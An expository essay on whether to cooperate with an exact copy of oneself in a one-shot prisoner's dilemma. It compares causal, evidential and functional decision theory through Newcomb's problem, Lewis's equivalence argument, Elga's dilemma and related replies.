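# Cooperating with a copy of oneself in the prisoner's dilemma, and whether it takes a new decision theory

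## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players must each either cooperate or defect. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if both defect than if both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each better terms for confessing. Confessing counts as defecting, and keeping silent as cooperating.

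Suppose the other player in a prisoner's dilemma is a copy of the agent, who reasons in exactly the same way and so will reach the same decision. Philosophers have disagreed since the late 1960s about whether the agent should cooperate. The case has become a standard test for decision theories, which are general accounts of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state it with these payoffs:

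| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, copy $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, copy $0 | $1,000 each |

Dollars stand for utility, a measure of how much an agent wants an outcome. Each player cares only about her own dollars. If the agent cared about the copy's winnings as much as her own, cooperating would be better for her in both columns and there would be no dilemma. The players meet once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

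Defecting earns the agent $1,000 more than cooperating in either column, so game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player could gain by switching alone.

### What makes the other player a copy

A copy, or twin, is another agent that runs the same decision procedure, the same way of getting from beliefs and goals to an act. An exact copy also has the same inputs. (The twins need not be siblings. Experimenters have had real twins play the game, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they cooperate more often than strangers do, but nothing suggests that they do so because of the arguments below.)

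The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past* (2021) gives a particularly clear version, in which the agent is a deterministic computer program. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, moves the copy far away, and runs both programs in simulated rooms that match in every detail. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, which gives the payoffs in the table above. Neither choice has any causal effect on the other. Carlsmith allows the distance to be so great that a signal sent at the speed of light when one program chooses would arrive only after the other has chosen.

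Still, the choices match, because a deterministic program has only one output for a given input. That rules out the top right and bottom left cells, where one player cooperates and the other defects. Carlsmith imagines a prize of ten million dollars for making the two whiteboards differ. The agent cannot win it, however unpredictable she tries to be, because every trick she thinks of occurs to the copy at the same moment. One reader of the essay proposed flipping a coin, but a coin inside the simulation lands the same way in both rooms, and a source of chance that differed between the rooms would mean the players no longer had the same input.

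Another reader objected that even two cells are too many, because the program is already written and only one of the two matching outcomes is consistent with it. Only one is, but the agent does not know which until she has finished deciding. Both cells are open in the sense that, as far as she knows, either could be the actual outcome. In a deterministic world, no choice is open in any stronger sense.

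The argument for defecting holds the copy's choice fixed and compares the agent's two options, but one of the two outcomes is impossible because the copy always chooses as the agent does. The argument for cooperating compares the outcomes in which both make the same choice, even though the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's.

### Newcomb's problem

The same conflict arises in a puzzle with a single chooser, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of the predictor's past predictions were correct.

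Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whether the opaque box is full or empty. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. More evidence of the predictor's skill does not seem to end the conflict. Leslie (1991) imagined having played 20,000 times against a predictor who had never been wrong, even though he had often chosen as randomly as he could at the last moment. He wrote that the grounds for opening both boxes could still seem as strong as ever. Philosophers are split. In a 2009 survey that Carlsmith cites, 31% favored two boxes and 21% favored one. The rest gave some other answer, very often that they did not know the problem well enough.

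### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

Several writers had noticed a likeness between the two puzzles. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued for something stronger, that the prisoner's dilemma simply is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He began by describing the dilemma from one prisoner's point of view:

1. I can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
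2. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now has any effect on whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if you leave your thousand.

Cooperating means leaving the thousand, and the three conditions give the payoffs in the table. Newcomb's problem shares the first two. Its third condition looks different, because I get the million if and only if the predictor foresaw that I would leave my thousand. Lewis argues by removing from this condition whatever does not matter to the choice, until the dilemma's third condition is a special case of what remains.

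The prediction in Newcomb's problem can come before, during or after the agent's choice, as long as the agent cannot affect it. The million need only depend on the result of some process that actually takes place and could support a belief about what the agent will do. A machine could carry out that process without anyone forming the belief.

The best example of such a process that Lewis can find is simulation, which means building a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of her situation, and seeing whether it takes its thousand. The third condition then becomes that the agent gets her million if and only if her replica leaves its thousand. The replica may be an atom-for-atom duplicate, but it could also be a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It doesn't have to be a good replica, since Lewis calculates that the two ways of reasoning disagree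 once the agent expects it to match her more than 50.05% of the time. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner, and using that person as the replica gives the dilemma's third condition again.

If the other player is an exact copy, the last steps of Lewis's argument are hardly needed, since the copy is already a perfect replica. Lewis also demands consistency between this case and Newcomb's problem. Someone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable has the same reason to cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner, and someone who takes both boxes because the contents are already settled has the same reason to defect. Lewis himself would take both boxes and defect, no matter how alike the partners were or how certain they were that they would decide alike.

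### Objections to the equivalence

José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that the argument eliminates one of the two problems it is meant to equate. He held that the other prisoner's choice can serve as a prediction only if each player is highly confident that the other is similar enough to her to act as a simulation. But a player that confident cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which their choices differ, and someone who rules out two of the four outcomes does not believe that she is in a prisoner's dilemma.

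Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, replies that Lewis did not require such confidence. Lewis's general condition requires only that the million depend on the outcome of some potentially predictive process. Another person's choice in the same situation is such a process even when it predicts badly, so the equivalence holds for ordinary prisoners who think all four combinations of choices are possible. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, had also defended Lewis's original position.

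As a reading of Lewis this seems correct, but it does not help with an exact copy, where the agent is certain of a match and two of the four outcomes really are impossible. For that case, *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a 2015 collection on the game, makes a more useful remark. On the usual analysis of a single play, mutual defection is the only live possibility, yet nobody concludes that there is no game. Even if Bermúdez is right that a game against an exact copy should not be called a prisoner's dilemma, the agent still has to press one of two buttons, with the same sums of money at stake.

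Bermúdez later added that a prisoner plays against someone who makes choices and has preferences, whereas Newcomb's predictor neither chooses nor prefers anything in the relevant sense. Badici answers that a predictor can be said to prefer true predictions to false ones, but that is a rather minimal preference. A better answer may be that Lewis was comparing the problems as one chooser faces them, and the other party's motives matter to that chooser only as a guide to what that party will do.

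Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, also objected that the predictor has no selfish ranking of outcomes, but his main target was Lewis's closing remark that prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life. The common ones, such as trade disputes and price wars, are repeated, often with the same partner, and always taking the thousand does badly over a long series. This is a reason not to draw lessons for trade policy from Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't affect the case of a single game against a copy.

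A point that Badici takes from J. Howard Sobel's 1985 work matters more here. Suppose a player is nearly certain that she will defect and, on separate grounds, nearly certain that the other player will defect too. She is then nearly certain that their choices will match. But if she learned that she was going to cooperate, she would have no reason to expect the other player to cooperate. Sobel concluded that some dilemmas in which a match is nearly certain are not Newcomb problems of the same strength, though he counted the case of psychological twins among those that are. The relevant quantity is therefore the match probability, q, which is the agent's probability that the other player makes the same choice as she does, given her choice. With an exact copy, q is 1 whichever way she chooses.

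### Superrationality

The twin case is older than Lewis's paper. Lewis credits Nozick's 1969 article with a prisoner's dilemma between twins, and lists Steven Brams, who wrote about the two problems together in 1975, among those who had already seen the connection. In 1977 Lawrence Davis argued that two prisoners should cooperate if they are enough alike, by which he meant that both are rational. Lewis remarked in a footnote that partners may also be alike in being irrational.

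The best-known popular argument for cooperating rests on Davis's kind of likeness. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, which appears in Hofstadter (1985), *Metamagical Themas*. He argued that if reasoning alone settles what to do, every ideal reasoner in the same position will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So either all of them cooperate or all of them defect, and each is better off if all cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

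Many people think this reasoning assumes telepathy. Hofstadter replied with the example of a pile of envelopes containing other people's answers to the division problem. A pupil who corrects her own answer from 49 to 39 will also change her mind about what is in the envelopes, but nobody would think the numbers inside had changed. Randomizing doesn't change the conclusion either. If both players in the table above cooperate with the same probability p, drawing independently, each can expect 1,000 + 999,000p dollars, which is highest when p is 1.

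Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends, each of whom made one choice to play against all the others. Every player would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Some of the six cooperated for reasons unrelated to his argument (one did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector). Scott Buresh gave the most instructive answer. He assumed that the others were thinking the same way he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and guessed that a third of the players would cooperate. He then treated that third as fixed and defected. He had used his hesitation as evidence about what the others would do, but had not used his final decision in the same way.

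We can learn little about copies from the experiment, since the twenty friends were not copies of one another. Superrationality also depends on the premise that there is a single rational choice for everyone in a symmetric situation. The twin case doesn't need that premise, because two runs of the same program agree whether it is written well or badly.

### Ordinary and exotic reasoning

Three theories give the agent advice:

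- **Causal decision theory (CDT)**: choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause.
- **Evidential decision theory (EDT)**: choose the act on condition of which one expects the best outcome, using ordinary conditional probability.
- **Functional decision theory (FDT)**: choose the output of one's decision procedure that would be best if everything computing that procedure gave the same output.

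Against an exact copy, a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) defects, while followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed FDT, acknowledge that cooperation with a twin is not new, because EDT already recommends it. So the twin case alone cannot show that anyone needs FDT.

Ordinary reasoning here means maximizing expected utility with probabilities over physical events, such as the agent or her copy pressing a button. The agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. She can treat her own choice as evidence about the copy's. The question is whether ordinary reasoning already gives everything that FDT gives, and what has to be added where it doesn't.

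There are two candidates, which people often lump together as exotic decision theory. The first is to vary the output of a mathematical function. An agent who follows FDT supposes that the function she computes outputs "defect", and that everything else computing that function, including her copy, therefore defects too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. She does not ask what her pressing the button indicates about the copy. Since the function has only one output on a given input, at least one of the outputs she considers is mathematically impossible. A claim about what would be true if a computation gave a different output from its actual one is called a logical counterfactual, and ordinary probability theory does not require such claims.

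The second candidate is to choose without updating on what one has learned. Suppose that before the agent chooses, she finds out that her copy, who had no such news, has already cooperated. If she updates in the ordinary way, she assigns probability 1 to the copy's cooperation, and defecting then gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. An updateless agent instead follows the policy (the rule for responding to whatever she might observe) that had the highest expected value before she observed anything, even if doing so now costs her $1,000.

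Neither addition requires the other. An agent can vary the output of a function while still using everything she has observed, and she can choose the best policy in advance using only ordinary conditional probabilities. Carlsmith, who finds EDT more attractive than many philosophers do, suspects that its attractive versions will also need something like the second addition.

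## Causal decision theory and the argument for defecting

According to the dominance argument, the agent should defect because nothing she does in her room affects what her copy does in its own, and she gets $1,000 more by defecting whichever choice the copy makes. Lewis, who would defect even against an exact copy, reasoned that a player who takes the thousand is better off than he would have been if he had left it, since his partner would have acted the same way regardless.

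The argument depends on the words "would have been". In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis distinguishes two conditionals that are both true in Newcomb's problem. The indicative one is that if I take one box, I will be a millionaire. The counterfactual one is that taking only one box would leave me $1,000 worse off than taking both will. He sets aside "back-tracking" counterfactuals, which reason from a different choice to a different past that would have led to it. An agent with a copy can likewise accept that if she cooperates, her copy will turn out to have cooperated, and also that her cooperating would make no difference to what the copy does. A follower of CDT chooses by the counterfactual. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, used such conditionals to build their version of the theory, in which the agent asks what would happen if she performed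 each act.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports the same conclusion with an imaginary friend who knows what is in the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you richer. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. You can therefore follow her advice without seeing the signal, even if she doesn't exist.

A friend who could see which button the copy pressed would always advise defecting, too. But she would also know which button the agent was going to press, because it is the same one. If the copy had cooperated, she would be recommending a choice that she knew the agent would not make. (If she actually gave the advice, the agent would have an input that the copy lacked, and the copy would no longer be exact.) A causal decision theorist can answer that the advice is still good even if the agent will not follow it.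 Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that answer is enough.

### The rule

CDT's instruction to hold fixed whatever the act does not cause has a compact form:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × V(a, s)

Here a is an act, s runs over the possible states of the world, and V(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. The sum is an ordinary expected utility except for the do( ) operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, mentions it as one of several ways to define the kind of supposing that CDT requires.

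An ordinary conditional probability, P(s | a), is the probability of s given that a happens, whatever caused a. P(s | do(a)) is the probability of s if an outside intervention sets the act to a. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, applying do(a) means deleting every arrow that points into the act, setting the act to a, and leaving the other arrows alone. This can change the probabilities of the act's effects, but not those of its causes. Fusco gives the example of a Rolex: learning that I own one is evidence that I am rich, because mostly rich people buy them, but acquiring one makes me poorer, because they are expensive.

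In the diagram for the twin case, the shared program has one arrow to the agent's act and another to the copy's. If we condition on her defecting in the ordinary way, we learn something about the program and hence about the copy, which must defect as well. If we apply do(defect), we delete the arrow from the program to her act, and the copy's act keeps whatever probability it had. Call the probability that the copy cooperates p. Then:

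- EU(defect) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000
- EU(cooperate) = 1,000,000p + 0(1 − p) = 1,000,000p

Defecting comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p, so the agent doesn't need to know what p is.

CDT's verdict also stays the same if p changes while she deliberates. As she becomes more confident that she will defect, she also becomes more confident that her copy will, and both sums fall together. In many other problems that involve predictors, such a change can reverse CDT's verdict. James Joyce, another leading defender of the theory, stressed in 2012 that Newcomb's problem is unusual because the verdict there never depends on how likely the agent thinks each of her own acts is. The same is true of a dilemma with a copy.

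### "Why aren't you rich?"

Two copies who follow CDT get $1,000 each, while two cooperators get $1,000,000 each. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem have long used the same kind of comparison to taunt those who take both, asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart.

Lewis replied that the two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, and they took all the money there was. He quoted Gibbard and Harper, who concluded that if someone is good at predicting behavior and pays well for predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Schwarz's textbook compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, but not because they fly business class. The same reply for copies is that a cooperator chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a defector chose between nothing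 and $1,000, so the cooperator had better options but took the smaller amount.

I find this reply weaker for copies than for boxes.

A passenger who already knows her bank balance learns nothing about her wealth from her choice of seat, but the agent doesn't know what her copy will do and has no better guide to it than her own decision. Also, as Carlsmith points out, nobody in the twin case sets out to reward irrationality. The million comes from the copy, who reasons just as the agent does. A defector can call it bad luck to have met another defector, but this happens to a follower of CDT every time she meets a copy.

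Lewis did not think that his reply should convince the other side. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people who will make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. If that choice is taking one box, then one-boxers can expect the million, which makes taking one box rational by that standard. If it is taking both boxes, then taking both becomes rational by the same reasoning. If the two choices are tied, the predictor never leaves the million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and there is no tie. Each case leads to a contradiction, so no such predictor is possible. Followers of EDT can become poor through their rationality only if they don't expect to, whereas followers of CDT can expect this in advance. Lewis called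 the result a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its own view of what the winnings prove.

In a letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker (1980) wrote that a two-boxer, once she has chosen, should bet that she will not get the million. If she had taken only one box, she should have bet that she would. But this gives her no reason to regret her choice, because choosing differently could have changed only the fair betting odds, not whether the million was there.

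### How philosophers divide

More professional philosophers favor taking two boxes than one, though not by much. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 people who gave a view accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31% favored one, and another 31% gave some other answer. These percentages exclude 714 people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The 2009 percentages included such people, so the higher figures in 2020 do not show that either side gained ground.

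Specialists are much less divided. Among 48 decision theorists, 73% favored taking two boxes and 21% favored taking one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a blog post that breaks the answers down by field. Its author thinks the specialists are badly wrong. They know the arguments best, but 48 is a small group, and the survey asked about boxes, not about copies.

### Binding oneself before and after the copying

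Suppose that on Monday the agent learns that someone will copy her on Tuesday, and that she and the copy will play on Wednesday. She can bind herself to cooperate, perhaps by altering her own program. If she does so on Monday, the copy will have the same commitment. Binding herself therefore causes the copy to cooperate, and she can expect $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. A follower of CDT would pay up to $999,000 to be able to bind herself.

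On Wednesday morning, accepting the same offer would leave her worse off. The copy already exists, so binding herself would affect only her own act and would cost her $1,000 whatever the copy does. She refuses, and so does her copy, which has received the same offer.

Followers of CDT would pay to stop acting on it. Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, does not think this is decisive against it by itself, because someone could pay people to turn themselves into almost anything. If a powerful being gave millions to everyone who believed that Paris is in Ohio, the belief might be worth acquiring, but it would still be false. His case for cooperating with a copy does not rest on the value of commitment, since he thinks the argument is equally good before and after the copying.

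Arguments from commitment and arguments from evidence are easy to confuse. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers followed EDT. Many agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent. A follower of EDT would take both boxes in that version, since she can already see whether the million is there.

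A follower of CDT who can rewrite her whole decision procedure fixes only part of the problem. Suppose someone copied her on Sunday and she rewrites herself on Monday. The change will affect any later copies of her and any predictions people make by examining her later, but not the Sunday copy. She judges the new procedure by its effects, so she designs it to cooperate with later copies and defect against the Sunday one. If the Sunday copy has had the same inputs throughout, it makes the same change at the same moment, and they still leave with $1,000 each.

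The same goes for a predictor who scanned her on Sunday, even one who foresaw the rewriting. In online discussions, the new procedure is called "Son-of-CDT". It ignores correlations that were already in place when the agent rewrote herself, because she had no causal reason to make it take them into account. In the standard twin case, the agent is copied before she hears of the game, so being able to rewrite herself does not help her.

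### Outcomes the agent knows to be impossible

Carlsmith's main objection is to the expected utilities themselves. Suppose the agent starts out 99% confident that her copy will defect. The CDT formula then values defecting at $11,000 and cooperating at $10,000. But she should expect neither amount, because she knows she will get $1,000 if she defects and $1,000,000 if she cooperates, just as she knows that anything she writes on her whiteboard will appear on the copy's. The formula gives different figures because each sum includes an outcome in which the two choices differ, which she knows cannot happen. A better estimate of the copy's probability of defecting would not help, because the same problem arises for any probability between 0 and 1.

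A defender of causal decision theory can answer that the sums are meant to compare two acts against the same background, not to forecast outcomes, so only the $1,000 difference between the acts matters. Stalnaker's distinction between odds and facts fits this answer well. But whichever way the copy chooses, the agent has to compare an outcome that can occur with one that can't to get that difference. The defender must therefore explain in what sense the copy would still have cooperated if the agent had defected, although both run the same deterministic program on the same input.

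### Bets on the past and on the laws

The philosopher Arif Ahmed made a related point in 2013 and 2014 without using copies. If the laws of nature are deterministic, then those laws and the state of the world long ago together fix what the agent will do now. Her act is therefore tied to the distant past as tightly as it is to the act of an exact copy, and she has no causal influence on either. Ahmed devised bets in which this matters, and Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, adapts two of them into a general dilemma.

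Let D be the claim that some particular deterministic laws hold, and suppose the agent thinks D is more likely true than false. In the first case, which Elga calls "Betting on the laws", she raises her hand to affirm D or keeps it down to deny D, and she wants only to be right. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

The other case, "Newcomb on the past", uses a claim H about the state of the world at the first moment of 1900. H is true if that state, together with the laws in D, implies that she raises her hand now. She gets a large prize if H is true and a small one if she keeps her hand down. With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the payoffs are:

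| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise hand** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Keep hand down** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the agent's own payoffs from the twin dilemma, with H in place of the copy's cooperation. She can't affect what happened in 1900, so the dominance argument applies and a follower of CDT keeps her hand down.

Elga proves that no theory of a very broad kind can give both answers. The proof covers every theory on which the value of an act is its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it, whatever sort of supposing the theory uses. Write P↑ for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P↓ for those on the supposition that she keeps it down. The proof then comes down to one chain:

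P↑(D) ≤ P↑(H) ≤ P↓(H) ≤ P↓(not D)

1. If her hand is up and D is true, then H is true, so H is at least as probable as D.
2. She should keep her hand down in "Newcomb on the past" however small the small prize is. That can be so only if H is no more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she doesn't.
3. If her hand is down and H is true, then D must be false, so "not D" is at least as probable as H.

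In "Betting on the laws", P↑(D) is the value of raising her hand and P↓(not D) is the value of keeping it down. The chain implies that raising it is never better, which contradicts the obvious answer. A follower of EDT easily avoids this problem because she raises her hand in both cases.

Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, lists several ways to avoid the problem without endorsing any. One could say that the agent's act influences what the laws are, or that the past would have been different if she had acted differently. One could also reject the idea that an act's value is its expected value on some supposition.

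Other proposals keep most of CDT but leave out possibilities that the agent cannot bring about. Boris Kment, for example, suggests (roughly) that she evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with every truth beyond her causal influence. When the other player is an exact copy, this would seem to favor cooperating. Her cooperating is compatible with those truths only if the copy also cooperates, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000. By the same reasoning, defecting is worth $1,000. The proposal therefore removes the impossible outcomes, but it also gives up the verdict that CDT's defenders wanted to keep, that she should defect.

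Joyce responded differently in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. He argued that if D is true, one of the agent's two options is impossible for her, though she doesn't know which, and so she is not really facing a decision. He concluded that she can ignore the possibilities in which D is true and base her choice on the others. This is harder to apply to a program that is certain it is deterministic, because it would have no other possibilities to consider.

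### Fusco's reply

Fusco accepts Elga's mathematics but denies that it shows CDT is mistaken. The proof assumes that the agent evaluates her acts with the same probabilities in both cases. The agent may begin with the same probabilities, but learning what the prizes are can change how likely she thinks she is to choose each act, and therefore what she believes about anything that predicts her choice.

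In the first of two examples, you live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go. You start out 75% confident that you will stay, and therefore that she predicted you would. Staying then has a causal expected value of $7.50, against $3.75 for going. On Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, you become more inclined towards the act that looks better, which here is staying. That makes you more confident that she predicted it, so staying looks better still, until you are sure that you will stay.

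In the companion example, a predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she predicted that you would stay, and you can collect another $5 in Secaucus if you go. This is a Newcomb problem in which going is better by $5 whatever she predicted, so you become sure that you will go. You start both examples with the same beliefs but end with different ones, and in each you choose the act that is best according to your final beliefs.

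The agent in Elga's cases can do likewise. When she bets on the laws, she can become confident that she will raise her hand, and therefore that H is true. When she faces "Newcomb on the past", she becomes confident that she will keep her hand down and that H is false. If someone offers her both bets at once, she faces a new problem whose payoffs are the sums of the original ones. Keeping her hand down dominates in that problem only if the small prize is worth more than winning the bet on the laws. Otherwise CDT does not commit her to keeping it down.

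This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it may fall short of Elga's premise that the agent ought to bet on the laws. Fusco prefers a more permissive theory than Skyrms's, on which an agent may choose any act that still looks best once she is nearly certain of performing it. On that theory, her beliefs are permitted to move towards betting on the laws, but not required to.

Fusco's reply also doesn't change the causal recommendation to defect in the twin case. Defecting is $1,000 better by the causal formula whatever the agent believes, so no change in her beliefs during deliberation will lead her to cooperate. As she becomes certain that she will defect, p falls to 0, and the formula gives defecting a value of $1,000, which is what she will get. It gives cooperating a value of $0, although she knows that if she cooperates, she will get $1 million.

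## Evidential decision theory: cooperating because one's choice predicts the copy's

A follower of EDT considers what she should expect given each act, not whether her act causes the copy's, and this requires only ordinary conditional probability. *Evidential decision theories*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, describes the rule as choosing the act that would be the best news if you learned you had decided on it.

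The formula differs from CDT's in one place:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(a, s)

The do( ) operator has gone, so the agent's act now counts as evidence about the shared program and the copy. The probability that an exact copy cooperates is 1 given that she cooperates and 0 given that she defects:

- EU(cooperate) = 1 × 1,000,000 + 0 × 0 = 1,000,000
- EU(defect) = 0 × 1,001,000 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

According to the Alignment Forum page, the first people to write down the principle of expected utility used ordinary conditional probabilities, and nobody called this method "evidential" until causal theories appeared. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the standard statement. Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) instead assumes that decision theorists were causal theorists all along. The early texts may not show which account is right, because in most decisions an act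 is evidence only about its own effects, and the evidential and causal formulas then agree.

### How reliable the match must be

EDT recommends cooperating with many inexact copies as well. Write T for the temptation payoff (defecting against a cooperator), R for the reward for mutual cooperation, P for the punishment for mutual defection, and S for the sucker's payoff (cooperating with a defector). In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. If the match probability q is the same whichever act the agent chooses, then:

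- EU(cooperate) = qR + (1 − q)S
- EU(defect) = qP + (1 − q)T

Cooperating is better when q(R − P) > (1 − q)(T − S). The left side is the advantage of cooperating when the players match, and the right side is the advantage of defecting when they don't, each multiplied by its probability. Solving for q gives the threshold:

q > (T − S) / ((R − P) + (T − S))

In the standard table T − S is 1,001,000 and R − P is 999,000, so the threshold is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005. This is Lewis's figure of 50.05%, which he wrote as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, r is 0.001. He added that r may be somewhat higher, because extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. If the thousand were worth a tenth as much as the million, the threshold would be only 0.55.

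Some other payoffs give a higher threshold. If T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 2 and 0, the threshold is 5/6. Against a copy that matches her 80% of the time, the agent expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so EDT recommends defecting. The threshold is above one half in every prisoner's dilemma, because T − S is larger than R − P. It is also always below 1, so EDT recommends cooperating with an exact copy whatever the sizes of the payoffs.

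If the copy's choice matches hers 99% of the time, her expected payoff under the standard table is $990,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) calculates the same values for taking one box and taking two in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is right 99% of the time.

Lewis averaged the match probabilities for the two acts because they can differ. If Sobel's player is 99% sure that the other player will defect whatever she does, her match probability is 0.99 if she defects and 0.01 if she cooperates. The average is one half, so under EDT she should defect. EDT's recommendation depends on how much her act changes the probability of the other player's act.

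These are subjective probabilities, which measure the agent's confidence and need not come from a record of past games. Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* gives the example of Red Cadeaux, a horse in the 2011 Melbourne Cup. The horse had never run in that race or against his rival Dunaden, yet a person could be more or less confident that he would win. An agent who has never met a copy can base q on what she knows about the copying, though q is much harder to estimate for a human partner.

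The expected payoff of playing against a copy can be calculated in the way game theorists normally do, without the assumption that the players' probabilities of cooperating are independent. *Breaking out of the prisoner's dilemma*, an article in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, starts from a game with payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and −1. If the players cooperate with independent probabilities p₁ and p₂, the first player's expected payoff is 3p₂ − p₁(1 + p₂), which is highest when p₁ is 0. Against a clone, p₁ and p₂ must be the same number p, so the expected payoff becomes 2p − p², which is highest when p is 1.

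### Control without causation

A common complaint about EDT is that it confuses causing good outcomes with receiving good news. Lewis called it an irrational policy of managing the news. Someone who buys a Rolex in order to be rich makes this mistake, and causal decision theorists think an agent who cooperates in order to have a cooperative copy makes it too.

Carlsmith uses a whiteboard example to argue that the copy is a different sort of case. If the agent wants the words "I am the egg man; you are the walrus" to appear on her copy's whiteboard, she can get them there by writing them on her own. She can get the copy to dance by dancing herself. When the two meet afterwards, she will find that it worked every time, though no signal passed between the rooms. The copy has the same power over her. If she writes "hello, this is a message from your copy", she will see a message from her copy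 on her own board, and there is no way to tell which of them sent it.

Carlsmith extends the example to the past. Suppose someone copied the program on Monday and locked the copy away, and the agent chooses on Friday. If she then unlocks the copy and runs it on Friday's inputs, it will choose as she did. Her choice on Friday settles what the Monday copy was always going to do, without changing anything about Monday. Carlsmith thinks this is no stranger than making decisions about the future in a deterministic world, where the future is also already fixed. If we had to ignore what an act reveals about facts that are already fixed, then in such a world we would also have to ignore anything we learned about the future.

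The Rolex buyer's plan fails because buying a watch for that reason is no sign of wealth, even if other people's watches are. The agent can't undermine the evidence in this way, because her copy shares whatever reason she acts on. The example supports EDT less when the correlation doesn't depend on reasoning, as when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. In such cases, EDT's defenders need a further argument (the "tickle defence").

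Thirty years before Carlsmith, the philosopher John Leslie imagined a similar case in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*. A traveller crossing a plain comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror, but when he pushes against it he feels flesh. The universe is symmetric and deterministic, and he has met his double. If he throws a stone at a bird, a second bird dies in the other half of the universe.

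Leslie thinks the traveller can ensure that his double throws a stone by throwing one himself, but does not think the traveller causes the second death. If the traveller sees a snake creeping up on his double, he runs because he knows that another snake must be creeping up on him. His running ensures that the double runs, but the double runs out of his own fear. Leslie calls this way of ensuring an action "quasi-causing". Unlike causation, it goes both ways, since the double also quasi-causes the traveller's throw, but Leslie thinks it is just as good for getting a bird killed.

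Leslie also insists that quasi-causing is more than having evidence. He claims that if the traveller were to throw, the double would throw, which Lewis would reject as a back-tracking counterfactual. A follower of EDT needs only the claim that if she does throw, her double does. Leslie therefore agrees with EDT about what to do, but his reason is closer to the one FDT gives.

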